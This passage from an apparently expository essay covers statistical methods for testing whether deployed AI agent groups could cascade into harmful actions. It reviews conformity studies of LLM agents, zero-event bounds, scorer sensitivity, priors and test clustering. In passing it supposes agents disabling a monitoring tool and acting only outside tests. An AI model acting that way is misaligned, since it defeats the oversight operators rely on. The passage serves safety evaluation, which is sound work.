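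A follow-up preprint from the same group comes closer to this. According to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), the group tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. Each agent's choice depended on both the majority and the model's own bias toward one side. Adding a constant, h, to βd in the formula is one way to represent this bias, and it moves the threshold to 50 × (1 − h/β) percent. A modest bias can make even a strong follower much more likely to be an instigator. For example, with β at 2 and h at 1, the threshold falls to 25 percent, and the chance of choosing the favored opinion when nobody else holds it rises from 1.8 to 12 percent.

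De Marzo and colleagues also varied the wording and the temperature. They estimated each probability from 200 runs when they changed the wording of the opinions or the temperature. The most advanced models gave similar curves for most of five differently worded prompts, but Llama 3 70B gave very different curves for two of them. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made no substantial difference, although it should have made the curve about five times flatter if the randomness came from a single draw between two letters. Most of the variation between runs therefore probably came from the shuffled names and ordering. If so, the curve describes behavior across slightly different contexts more than repeated runs of one context.

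### Why long lists weaken the response

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether β falls in larger groups because models lose count in long lists. They asked the same models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. With nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time, although it could not follow the majority even in groups of 20. They attributed the fall in β to the social framing rather than to an inability to count.

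Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on six models, four of them newer than any that De Marzo and colleagues had tested. Itkin reached a different conclusion from theirs, attributing the limit on group size to how well a model reads the list. When three-quarters of the list supported one opinion, the models always adopted it, however long the list was. When the majority was slim, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B followed it less reliably as the list grew, while Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's chat model showed no such decline. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the exact totals alongside the list, its decline disappeared.

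However, Itkin also found that GPT-4o showed no decline when asked only which opinion was more common. This agrees with De Marzo and colleagues' counting test and suggests that GPT-4o can read a long list when a question requires it. The two sets of results are consistent if GPT-4o does not reliably read the whole list before choosing its own opinion.

The estimated limits are harder to reconcile. Itkin estimates GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents, more than ten times De Marzo and colleagues' figure. Itkin defines the limit as the group size at which β falls to 1, a looser standard than complete agreement, and warns that the method overestimates β in small groups.

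In a threshold test, the format of the report can change the curve. An agent could be told "Two of the other 99 agents have disabled the tool" or be shown a list of the 99 agents with those two marked. The exposure is the same in both cases, but the join probabilities could differ. The test should use the format that the deployed agents will see.

### Reported peers and interacting peers

In most of these measurements, the other agents exist only as entries in a prompt. This takes little compute and lets the tester set the exposure exactly and run each test independently. But real peers give reasons, answer objections and react to what the agent does. They also rarely produce the exposures a tester wants to study, because the agents in an ordinary group might all do nothing.

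How readily a model follows its peers also depends on who it is told they are. Dolan describes another preprint by De Marzo and two colleagues, in which models judged simple images, for example by picking the line that matched a reference line. On their own, the models were always right. They began to make mistakes when told that a group of other participants had given a wrong answer. They made more mistakes when the participants were described as scientists or judges than when they were described as children or chatbots. A test that doesn't say who the peers are may therefore overstate or understate the effect of other AI agents.

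A curve measured by giving an agent a list of peers' reported opinions can sometimes predict what a real group will do. De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents. They updated one agent at a time, showing it the current opinions of all the others. The time the groups took to agree closely matched the formula's prediction. This was a favorable case because the agents had no memory and learned about each other only through the same kind of list used to measure the curve. The researchers also ran the largest group, of 1,000 agents, only once.

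Group size can complicate the prediction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines groups of agents built from the same model and performing the same task. Such groups can reach opposite outcomes simply because one is larger, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London. A tester should therefore check a join curve against real groups, preferably of more than one size, before using it to predict a deployment of 1,000 agents.

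### Agents with hidden disagreement

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tested something close to Kuran's preference falsification in agents that talked to each other. In each scenario, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompts gave 16 agents a private belief against the policy and four a belief in favor of it. The opponents' prompts also said that the group supported the policy and told them to fit in. YS ran 100 scenarios on each of eight models.

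Between 64 and 94 percent of the opponents conformed, depending on the model. YS counted neutral statements as conforming, so these figures include agents that kept their views to themselves as well as agents that endorsed the policy. A keyword search scored the statements. In a check on one model, it agreed with human judges 82 percent of the time, and the judges found more conformity than it did.

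After two rounds of discussion, YS inserted a message from a dissenter who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. It counted the result as a cascade if opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. That happened in 48 percent of scenarios for GPT-4o, in 26 percent or fewer for the other seven models, and in none for Kimi-K2.7.

Claiming more support did not always make a cascade more likely. When the dissenter claimed to have spoken to several people who agreed, the cascade rate rose from 48 to 64 percent for GPT-4o and from 9 to 47 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. When the dissenter cited an anonymous poll showing that 80 percent of the group opposed the policy, the rates were 25 and 36 percent. A simple threshold model would predict the largest cascade from the poll. Agents may be responding to people they believe have spoken up, whereas a poll shows only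 what others privately think. A threshold test may therefore give different results depending on whether the agent is told that others agree with an action or that they have taken it.

The experiment cannot show how often models would oppose a policy on their own, because the prompts created the private opposition. It gives better evidence about conformity. When YS removed the description of the group's views and the instruction to fit in, between 52 and 92 percent of opponents still conformed. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction. But the prompt apparently still labeled the agent's opinion as a private belief, and that label alone could discourage an agent from voicing it.

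### Averages and the low tail

The table separates what the experimenters built into their agents from what they observed in the models.

| Study | Set by the prompt or the experimenter | Observed in the models | How the study reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Initial opinions, split evenly | Tendency to adopt the majority opinion | Average curve for each model and group size |
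| Itkin | The mix of opinions in each list | Weaker response to slim majorities in long lists, for some models | Average curve for each model and group size |
| YS | Private beliefs and, in the main version, an instruction to fit in | Conformity without that instruction, and responses to a dissenter | Average rates by model, topic and strength of authority |

None of these studies reports the low tail, meaning how often an agent acts when nobody else has, or when only one or two others have, and how much that varies between contexts. De Marzo and colleagues' formula does give a figure for zero exposure, but it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a choice between two meaningless letters. Itkin found that models always followed a three-quarters majority in the runs, but this doesn't rule out exceptions as rare as one in a thousand.

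YS's discussions could supply part of what is missing. An opponent who speaks before anyone has objected is at zero exposure, and one who speaks after a single objection has seen one other agent act. Grouping the statements by the number of earlier objections would give a rough join curve with real peers. However, this curve would be for voicing disagreement, and more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's opponents did that even under pressure to fit in. A harmful action may be thousands of times rarer, in which case most tests will not produce a single example.

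## What a test with no positive result proves

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 agents at a low exposure, drawing their contexts at random from those the deployment might contain, and none of them acts. The tail probability, p, may still be above zero. If p were 1 in 1,000, about 37 percent of such tests would have no positive result.

The usual margin of error cannot express this uncertainty because it is calculated from the observed rate, and when that rate is zero, the margin is zero too. A thousand tests with no positive result would then seem to prove that no agent will ever act. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper on medical studies, warns that the common approximations fail when a study finds no adverse events, and adds that researchers seldom report an interval then.

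Another popular method, the bootstrap, measures uncertainty by resampling the observed results many times. Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, point out that it cannot account for anything missing from the sample. For example, resampling 1,000 clean results can produce only clean results.

### The zero-event bound

A tester can instead calculate an upper confidence bound, as the light-bulb inspector did after finding three bad bulbs. If the tests are independent and each has probability p of a positive result, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The tester picks a small probability, α, and rules out every value of p that would produce a clean result less often than that. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = α, so it is

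p_max = 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05), the zero-event bound after 1,000 clean tests is 0.299 percent, or about 1 in 334.

At 95 percent confidence, the bound is roughly 3/n. This is because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) falls to 0.05 when np is about 2.996. For 30 tests, the approximation gives 10 percent, compared with an exact figure of 9.5 percent, and the two get closer as n grows. The numerator rises to about 4.6 for 99 percent confidence and 6.9 for 99.9 percent.

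Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples concerns a contrast dye used in radiology. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) reuse it in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new dye to 167 patients, and none has reacted.

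The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new dye's risk, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. Even if the two dyes were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions about 78 percent of the time. The absence of reactions is therefore very weak evidence that the new dye is safer. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors and surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about a zero complication rate.

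### Seeing a case, bounding p and estimating p

A tester needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case when p is 1 in 10,000. If none of them finds a case, the tester can conclude from the same equation, with 95 percent confidence, that p is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

Although the numbers match, a tester can establish this bound only if every test is negative, whereas finding a case takes a positive result. A population well below the limit may still fail. If p is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, 30,000 tests will produce at least one case about 26 percent of the time.

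The tester can still report a bound after seeing one case, but the numerator rises from 3.0 to about 4.7. Supporting the same limit would then take about 47,400 tests, or about 63,000 with two cases. The tester should choose the stopping rule before starting. Someone who plans 30,000 tests, sees one case and then decides to run another 17,500 gives the population a second chance to pass. If p were exactly 1 in 10,000, the population would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

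Estimating p takes many more tests. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the error relative to the quantity itself, which for small p is close to

1/√(np).

The expected number of cases is np, so precision depends on how many cases the tester sees. Clean runs improve it only if continued testing finds more cases. Reducing the relative standard error to 10 percent takes about 100 cases.

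Engineers face the same problem with cascading power failures. In *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013) calculate that estimating a rare event's probability to within a factor of 2, at 95 percent confidence, requires 11 occurrences in simulated or observed data. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, finding 11 takes about 110,000 tests on average.

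A tester can use this figure without knowing p in advance by testing until the eleventh positive result. If the tests are independent, dividing 11 by the number of tests run gives an estimate of p within a factor of 2 of the true value about 97 percent of the time.

The following table compares the tasks for a p of 1 in 10,000, always at 95 percent probability or confidence.

| Task | Cases | Tests |
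|---|---|---|
| See at least one case | 1 or more | 30,000 |
| Show that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Show the same after one positive result | 1 | 47,400 |
| Estimate p to within a factor of 2 | 11 | about 110,000 |
| Estimate p to within 10 percent | about 384 | about 3.8 million |

Tindemans and Strbac note that the blackout calculation applies only to events that either happen or do not. The average size of a cascade is harder to estimate, because a few enormous cascades could account for most of the average and a sample of 11 might include none of them.

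*WARNING* (2010), a paper on physics-style methods in finance, argues that rare events are hard to analyze because of a purely statistical approach, not because they are rare. If testers understood what made an agent act early, they could look for that cause directly. Until they understand this, they have to wait for cases to appear, although importance sampling and multilevel splitting can shorten the wait.

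### From clean tests to a deployment

An operator has to turn this bound on p into a limit on the risk of a cascade. When the required number, r, is 1, that risk depends on the chance that N independent agents include at least one instigator, which is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

After n clean tests, the highest p still allowed makes 1 − p equal to α^(1/n). The chance that the deployment contains no instigator is then α^(N/n). If the operator will tolerate a risk of ε, this has to be at least 1 − ε, which requires

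n = N × ln(α) / ln(1 − ε).

At 95 percent confidence and a tolerated risk of 1 percent, the operator needs about 298 times as many clean tests as agents it plans to deploy. That is about 29,800 tests before deploying 100 agents and about 2.98 million before deploying 10,000.

Running one test for each deployed agent (n = N) provides little assurance. Even if every test is clean, the chance that the deployment contains an instigator could be as high as 95 percent.

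The numbers become much more manageable when a cascade needs several low-threshold agents. In a large deployment with a small p, the number of such agents approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. Its mean is λ = Np, and the probability of at least r low-threshold agents is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + ... + λ^(r−1)/(r−1)!).

The operator finds the λ that makes this equal to the tolerated risk, and needs about 3N/λ tests with no positive result. For r = 5 and a tolerated risk of 1 percent, λ is about 1.28. With 10,000 agents, p may be as high as 1.28 in 10,000, so about 23,400 tests are enough. That is less than a hundredth of the number needed for r = 1.

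The next table gives the number of clean tests required before deploying 10,000 agents, at 95 percent confidence.

| Required number, r | Tolerated risk 10% | Tolerated risk 1% | Tolerated risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284,000 | 2.98 million | 29.9 million |
| 2 | 56,300 | 202,000 | 660,000 |
| 5 | 12,300 | 23,400 | 40,500 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 7,300 | 10,100 |

When r is larger, reaching a lower risk also takes a smaller proportional increase in tests. When λ is small, the chance of getting at least r low-threshold agents is roughly proportional to λ^r. Halving p therefore halves the risk if r is 1, but at very low risks it divides the risk by about 32 if r is 5. Lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes ten times as many tests in the first row and fewer than twice as many in the last two.

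The rows involve different kinds of test, however. For r = 1, a positive result is an agent that acts when nobody else has. For r = 5, it is any agent that acts when four or fewer others have. These agents will usually outnumber instigators, so it is harder to get no positive results. The operator also needs evidence that r is 5.

### How the number changes with the size of the deployment

If r stays at 5 while the deployment grows from 10,000 agents to 100,000, the number of clean tests required at a 1 percent risk grows tenfold, from 23,400 to about 234,000. In some of Whitney's simulated networks, however, a cascade needs a fixed share of the agents. If that share is 0.05 percent, r rises from 5 to 50 and the number of tests required falls to about 8,600.

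If the critical share stays fixed as the deployment grows, the number of tests needed approaches 3 divided by that share, or about 6,000 in this case. In a very large deployment, the proportion of low-threshold agents will be almost exactly p, so the operator only has to show that p is below the critical share.

All these figures assume that the deployed agents are independent draws from the same population as the tests. Suppose instead that the 10,000 agents work in 2,000 teams of five, and that teammates are so alike that either all of them are low-threshold agents or none are. With p at 1.28 in 10,000, the chance of getting at least five low-threshold agents is then about 23 percent instead of 1 percent, because a single low-threshold team supplies all five. Correlation among the tests can also weaken the result, because tests that resemble one another provide less information than independent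 ones.

The tested contexts also have to come from the same population as the ones the agents will face in deployment. If the tester draws contexts from ordinary office tasks and the operator deploys the agents on security work, a clean result bounds p only for office tasks.

### When the test misses real cases

So far, we have assumed that every low-threshold agent produces a positive result when tested. In practice, the scorer, whether a person or a program, may overlook some of them. For example, an agent might disable a monitoring tool with an unusual command, and a scorer that searches only for the usual one would record a negative result.

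The sensitivity of a test, s, is the probability that it detects a real case. Positive results then occur at a rate of sp, so the zero-event bound applies to sp, and the bound on p itself becomes approximately

3/(sn).

Deploying 10,000 agents with r = 1 and a 1 percent risk requires 2.98 million clean tests if the test has perfect sensitivity. A sensitivity of 80 percent raises that number to about 3.73 million, and a sensitivity of 50 percent raises it to twice the original 2.98 million.

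The tester also has to estimate s, possibly from few examples. Suppose a scorer correctly identifies all 20 runs in which the tester knows the harmful action occurred. No misses in 20 runs is another zero-event result, so the miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, and the cautious figure for s is 86 percent. Since this figure and the bound on sp can each be wrong 5 percent of the time, the combined bound on p has a guaranteed confidence of only 90 percent.

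The 20 examples would also have to resemble the cases the scorer will be used on. If some agents would act in deployment but never in a test, perhaps because they respond to some feature of the test environment, s is zero for those agents, and more runs in the same environment would not find them.

### When most of the alarms are false

A scorer can also flag a harmless run as harmful. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, and the scorer flags every harmful run and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. A million tests would produce about 100 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so about ten of every eleven flags would be false.

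If f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

sp / (sp + (1 − p)f).

Doctors call this share the positive predictive value. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, had to calculate it for Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who had tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps 1 in 250,000 babies. The new screening test had given negative results for 13,000 newborns before her, so nobody had seen it produce a false positive.

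If the test's false-positive rate was really zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. But the rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 13,000, and at that rate the probability that she had it was only 1.7 percent. From the test's record of no false positives alone, the family could put the probability anywhere from 1.7 to 100 percent. Smith and colleagues combined that record with their judgment about the test's likely error rate and estimated 5.3 percent. Further tests showed that Casey did not have the disorder.

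A new scorer for AI agents could easily be in the same position. If it had checked 13,000 harmless runs without an error and p were 1 in 10,000, the chance that its first flag was real could be anywhere from about 30 to 100 percent.

Winkler and colleagues use Casey's case to argue against using worst-case figures in later calculations. Assuming a high false-positive rate, which can seem cautious, lowers the estimated probability that the baby is ill. A tester who made the same assumption about a scorer would be too ready to dismiss a real early mover as a false positive.

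### Confirming a flag

False positives also mean that a large batch of tests will almost always produce some flags. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 30,000 runs will contain about 30 false flags. The tester can claim the zero-event bound only after examining every flag and finding that none is real. If the tester cannot tell whether any of the 30 flags is real and counts them all as real, the upper bound on p is about 1 in 740 instead of 1 in 10,000.

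A second check can remove most of the false flags. In the million tests with 100 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, a second scorer that catches every real case and makes independent mistakes at the same rate would keep the 100 correct flags and about one false one. But if the scorers share a weakness, and the second repeats just one in ten of the first one's false flags, about half the remaining flags would be false. Checking the log to see whether the tool actually went offline is therefore a better second test than giving the same transcript to a similar program.

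Running the agent again in the same context measures how likely it is to repeat the action. If its join probability there is 1 percent, it will fail to repeat the action in about 99 of 100 reruns, even though the original action was real. A set of 300 reruns with no further action would still be consistent with a join probability of up to 1 percent. Reruns can help explain where the risk comes from, but they should not overturn a flag that the record of the original run supports.

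Requiring a second check to confirm each flag lowers sensitivity. If two independent checks each catch 90 percent of real cases, only 81 percent of real cases pass both. The bound must use this lower figure for s. A second check also cannot recover real cases that the first scorer missed.

### Adding what the tester believed beforehand

The zero-event bound does not give the probability that p is below some value. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely each value of p seemed before the tests. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test results to give a posterior distribution, which describes how likely each value seems afterwards.

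A convenient family of priors, called beta distributions, has two parameters, a and b. A Beta(a, b) prior has an average of a/(a + b). After k cases in n tests, it becomes

Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The prior therefore has the same effect as *a* + *b* earlier tests that found *a* cases. Tindemans and Strbac describe such parameters as pseudo-observations, which carry the same weight as real ones.

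When there are many cases, the choice of prior hardly matters. Smith and colleagues give the example of 100 false positives in 1.3 million tests, where any reasonable prior would lead to nearly the same estimate. With no cases, the data don't outweigh the prior's parameter a, and the estimate can depend on it heavily.

Priors meant to express ignorance don't avoid the problem. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p as equally likely. For the 167 patients who received the new dye, it gives a 95 percent chance that p is below 1.8 percent, practically the same upper limit as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice and gives a limit of about 1.1 percent. With priors of the form Beta(a, a), the limit approaches zero as a does. Winkler and colleagues also object that these symmetrical priors put half their probability on values of p above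 50 percent, which nobody would believe about a serious drug reaction.

They prefer a prior based on what doctors know about the old dye. They set the prior's average at the old dye's risk, 0.15 percent, and assume a 95 percent chance that the new dye's risk is below 0.75 percent. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgments. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95 percent upper limit on the new dye's risk is 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the limit the rule of three gives from the same data.

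The prior fitted to the two judgments, about the average and the upper limit, gives the new dye a better than even chance of causing serious reactions in fewer than 1 in 100 million patients. This belief is much stronger than either judgment and isn't obvious from them. A doctor who found both judgments reasonable might well reject it, and much of the improvement from 1.8 to 0.11 percent depends on it.

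The effect on a deployment of AI agents can be larger still. Averaging over the posterior distribution after n clean tests, the probability that the next N agents will include no instigator is approximately

((n + b) / (n + b + N))^a.

The table shows how many clean tests would bring the probability of at least one instigator among 10,000 agents down to 1 percent.

| Prior | Clean tests required |
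|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 990,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 492,000 |
| The prior for the new dye, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 37,000 |

The first figure, 990,000 tests, is about a third of the 2.98 million calculated earlier because it meets a weaker standard. With 2.98 million clean tests, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the risk is no more than 1 percent, while with 990,000 the risk is 1 percent on average and could be higher. The uniform prior doesn't explain this gap, since it nearly reproduces the rule of three, but the further drop to 37,000 comes entirely from the choice of prior. The operator cannot tell from clean results which row is right, because 37,000 tests would almost always all come back clean whether p were 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion.

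Smith and colleagues suggest setting the prior before testing starts by interviewing the people who know most about the test, with questions such as whether they would rather bet on a coin landing heads or on the rate being below 1 in 1,000. Where these experts disagree, a tester can report the result for each prior. If all the results lead to the same decision about deployment, nobody has to settle the disagreement.

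Tests of earlier versions of a model are another possible source for the prior. After n clean tests of the new version, a Beta(1, b) prior gives a bound of about 3/(n + b), as if the tester had run b more clean tests on that version. An operator with a million clean tests of the previous version could set b to a million and barely test the new one. That would be justified only if the update had not changed how readily the model acts first, which is one of the things the new tests are meant to check.

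## Dividing tests among models, contexts, prompts and repeated runs

A tester who reports 100,000 clean runs may have tested only 100 contexts, 1,000 times each. If all the runs were independent, the zero-event bound would be about 1 in 33,000. But if an agent's willingness to act first depends mainly on its context, the runs don't support that bound, because most runs repeat what the first few in the same context already showed.

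Test results can vary with the model version, the context and the wording of the prompt. They can also vary between runs, because a model may act in one run but not in the next, even with identical input. Strictly speaking, a reworded prompt is a new context, but two wordings of one task usually have more in common than two tasks do, so it helps to treat wording as a separate source of variation. Even so, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a query can shift the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

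An operator who will deploy one fixed version of a model needs to test only that version. Anyone making a claim about language models in general has to test a sample of them, and few are available. If ten independently chosen models all passed, as many as 26 percent of such models could still be susceptible. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, raises the same problem for rankings. It treats each model as a cluster, meaning a group of related results, and notes that the usual error formulas need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 models, a significance test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time.

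### What a repeated run is worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between contexts. It also equals the correlation between two runs in the same context. It ranges from 0, when the context makes no difference, to 1, when every run in a context has the same result.

To see how ρ affects precision, take m runs in one context, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum is the m individual variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

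(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent runs would have a variance of σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally precise.

With a ρ of 0.1 and 1,000 runs in each of 100 contexts, the design effect is 100.9, so the 100,000 runs are worth about 990 independent tests. Across the same 100 contexts, 10 runs per context would be worth about 526 independent tests in total, and 100 runs per context about 917. More runs in these contexts could not bring the total above 1,000, because each context is worth at most 1/ρ, or 10, independent tests.

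Published correlations are often higher than 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents 64 times on each task in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. At those values, 1,000 runs of one task are worth between 1.3 and 3.3 independent tests. The GAIA correlations are for success at a task, and the willingness to start a harmful action may cluster more or less strongly.

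Suppose an agent acts only in a few susceptible contexts. For such a rare behavior, the correlation ρ is nearly equal to the join probability in those contexts. If one run produces the action, its context must be susceptible, so a second run there will produce it with that probability. A run in another context almost never will, because few are susceptible. A ρ of 0.1 therefore means that agents act in about a tenth of runs in susceptible contexts.

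With 1,000 runs in each context, a tester would almost certainly see the action in any susceptible context. If the action never appears in 100 contexts, then at most about 3 percent of contexts are susceptible. If agents in susceptible contexts act a tenth of the time, the tail probability, p, is at most about 0.3 percent, the same bound as 990 tests with no events would give. More runs in the same 100 contexts would not lower the 3 percent.

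A tester with no positive results cannot estimate ρ, because the results do not vary within or between contexts. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count the 100 contexts as 100 tests. Running each context only once avoids the problem, because if the tester draws the contexts independently, the runs are independent and the zero-event bound applies whatever ρ is.

### More contexts or more runs

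Suppose one context in 1,000 is susceptible, and agents there act in half of their runs. A tester who can do 3,000 runs has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one case with one run in each of 3,000 contexts, but a 26 percent chance with ten runs in each of 300. The table also shows what happens when agents in susceptible contexts act less often.

| Join probability in susceptible contexts | 3,000 contexts, 1 run each | 300 contexts, 10 runs each | 30 contexts, 100 runs each |
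|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 26% | 18% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

One run per context is best in every row, because a second run in a context helps only if the first one missed. When agents rarely act even in susceptible contexts, the first run usually misses, so a second helps almost as much as a run in a new context. How the runs are divided between new contexts and repeats then hardly matters until the number of contexts becomes very small.

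The same rule applies to estimating an average. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. With n tasks and T runs of each, it is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task. For a fixed total of nT runs, the second part is constant, and the first shrinks as n grows. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

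They also recommend a standard error formula that treats every run as independent, which conflicts with this calculation. In the 100-task design, that formula would understate the standard error by almost half.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the rule on agents that search for documents to answer questions. They compared two search strategies in three designs that used almost the same number of model tokens, the units of text that developers usually pay for. The first design had 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search. Its standard error was 33 percent lower than with 174 questions and five answers per search, and 13 percent lower than with 298 questions and three searches per question.

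The advantage of new questions over repeated answers was less clear when measured in money, because new questions added a cost that repeated answers did not. The 446-question design needed 5,435 search requests and the 174-question design needed 2,128. Once Ning and colleagues included fees, they could not tell which design was more efficient.

In their temperature test, lowering the temperature for the final answers to zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3 to 3.4 percent, but it did not make the comparison between the two strategies more precise. Most of the uncertainty came from the questions and searches, which the lower temperature did not affect.

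A pilot study can show where the variation comes from, but it needs more than two runs per context. When Ning and colleagues used two searches per question, they attributed about 70 percent of the variance to questions and 17 percent to searches. With five searches per question on the same 48 questions, the estimates were 32 and 55 percent.

When comparing two versions of a model, it helps to run both in the same contexts, because differences between contexts then affect both versions and partly cancel out. *Who Gets Named* makes an exception for comparisons between its four models and does not apply the design effect, which would wrongly widen their error margins.

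### When a new context is expensive

Building a realistic workplace for an agent, with files, tools and other agents' messages, can cost far more than running it again. If preparing a context costs as much as c runs, and agents in susceptible contexts act with probability s, the best number of runs per context, m, is the one that maximizes

[1 − (1 − s)^m] / (c + m).

The numerator is the chance of detecting a susceptible context, and the denominator is the resources needed to test it. The share of contexts that are susceptible does not affect the answer as long as it is small.

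| Join probability in susceptible contexts | Best m if preparing a context costs nothing | If it costs 10 runs | If it costs 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| 1% | 1 | 42 | 114 |

But the tester does not know s. Suppose setting up a context takes as much effort as ten runs. A tester who chooses three runs per context because s might be 50 percent gets only about a third of the achievable efficiency if s is really 1 percent. Choosing 42 runs is about as inefficient if s is really 50 percent. A compromise of 11 runs gives at least 70 percent of the achievable efficiency in all three rows.

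Angell and colleagues found evidence that s can be very small. They gave five models 313 openly harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 1.6 and 64 percent.

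Many contexts that looked safe in one run were therefore weakly susceptible. The models were small and answered single questions, so the result may not carry over to agents deciding whether to copy one another. Still, it shows why one run is not enough to call a context safe. One run in each of many contexts can bound p for the whole population, but identifying the dangerous contexts takes repeated runs.

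### Two-stage testing for disease

Veterinarians face the same choice when they try to show that a country is free of an animal disease. Infection usually clusters in particular herds, pens or farms, and WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, an international standard, requires surveys to take that into account. Inspectors commonly use two-stage sampling, choosing herds at random and then animals within each chosen herd. A herd corresponds to a context, and testing an animal corresponds to a run.

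The survey has to start with a design prevalence, the level of infection it should be able to detect. Stevenson and Sergeant's *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR* gives an example with 20,000 herds. The inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting the disease if it has reached at least 0.5 percent of herds and at least 5 percent of the animals in each infected herd. With a test that detects 90 percent of infected animals, they need to test 66 animals from each of 656 herds, or about 43,300 in total.

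If the inspectors tested only one animal per herd, they would need to test about 13,100 animals on as many farms. The two-stage design is cheaper if visiting a farm costs more than about 2.4 times as much as testing an animal. *A Cross-Sectional, Population-Based, Seroepidemiological Study of Rift Valley Fever*, which measured how common the disease was in Cameroonian cattle, assumed that a farm visit cost 12 times as much as an animal test and arrived at 88 herds with 15 animals tested in each. Ausvet offers a calculator that finds the cheapest combination of herds and animals per herd for given costs.

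The number of tests needed depends on the design prevalence, which is how common a problem is assumed to be when the tests are planned. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calls for sampling 62 herds in each area and nine animals per herd, which is meant to detect infection present in 5 percent of herds and in 30 percent of the animals in an infected herd. An AI tester who used only 62 contexts could reliably detect only a common problem.

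Veterinarians have an advantage over AI testers because they can often get a list of herds. A Swedish survey of *Salmonella* in sheep, *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae*, began with a government list of 16,478 herds. Nobody has a list of all the contexts in which an operator's agents will work, so a tester has to build one from past records or guesses.

### Copies of one model

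Agents in a deployment can be clustered in the same way as tests. If 100 agents run on one model and all receive the same alarming message, their thresholds may all drop at once.

This correlation appears when copies of a model share circumstances as well as weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior). Copies are likely to react in the same way to a common instruction, a software failure or a news report, while a mixed group of models might not. Shared weights alone are not enough, because once a tester has measured p for a particular model, copies of it in independently drawn contexts are independent draws with that same p.

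A beta-binomial model can represent shared circumstances. It draws one value of p for the whole deployment from a beta distribution, then independently gives each agent a low threshold with probability p. Every row of the table has 100 agents and an average p of 1 percent, so the average number of low-threshold agents is always one and only the correlation between agents changes.

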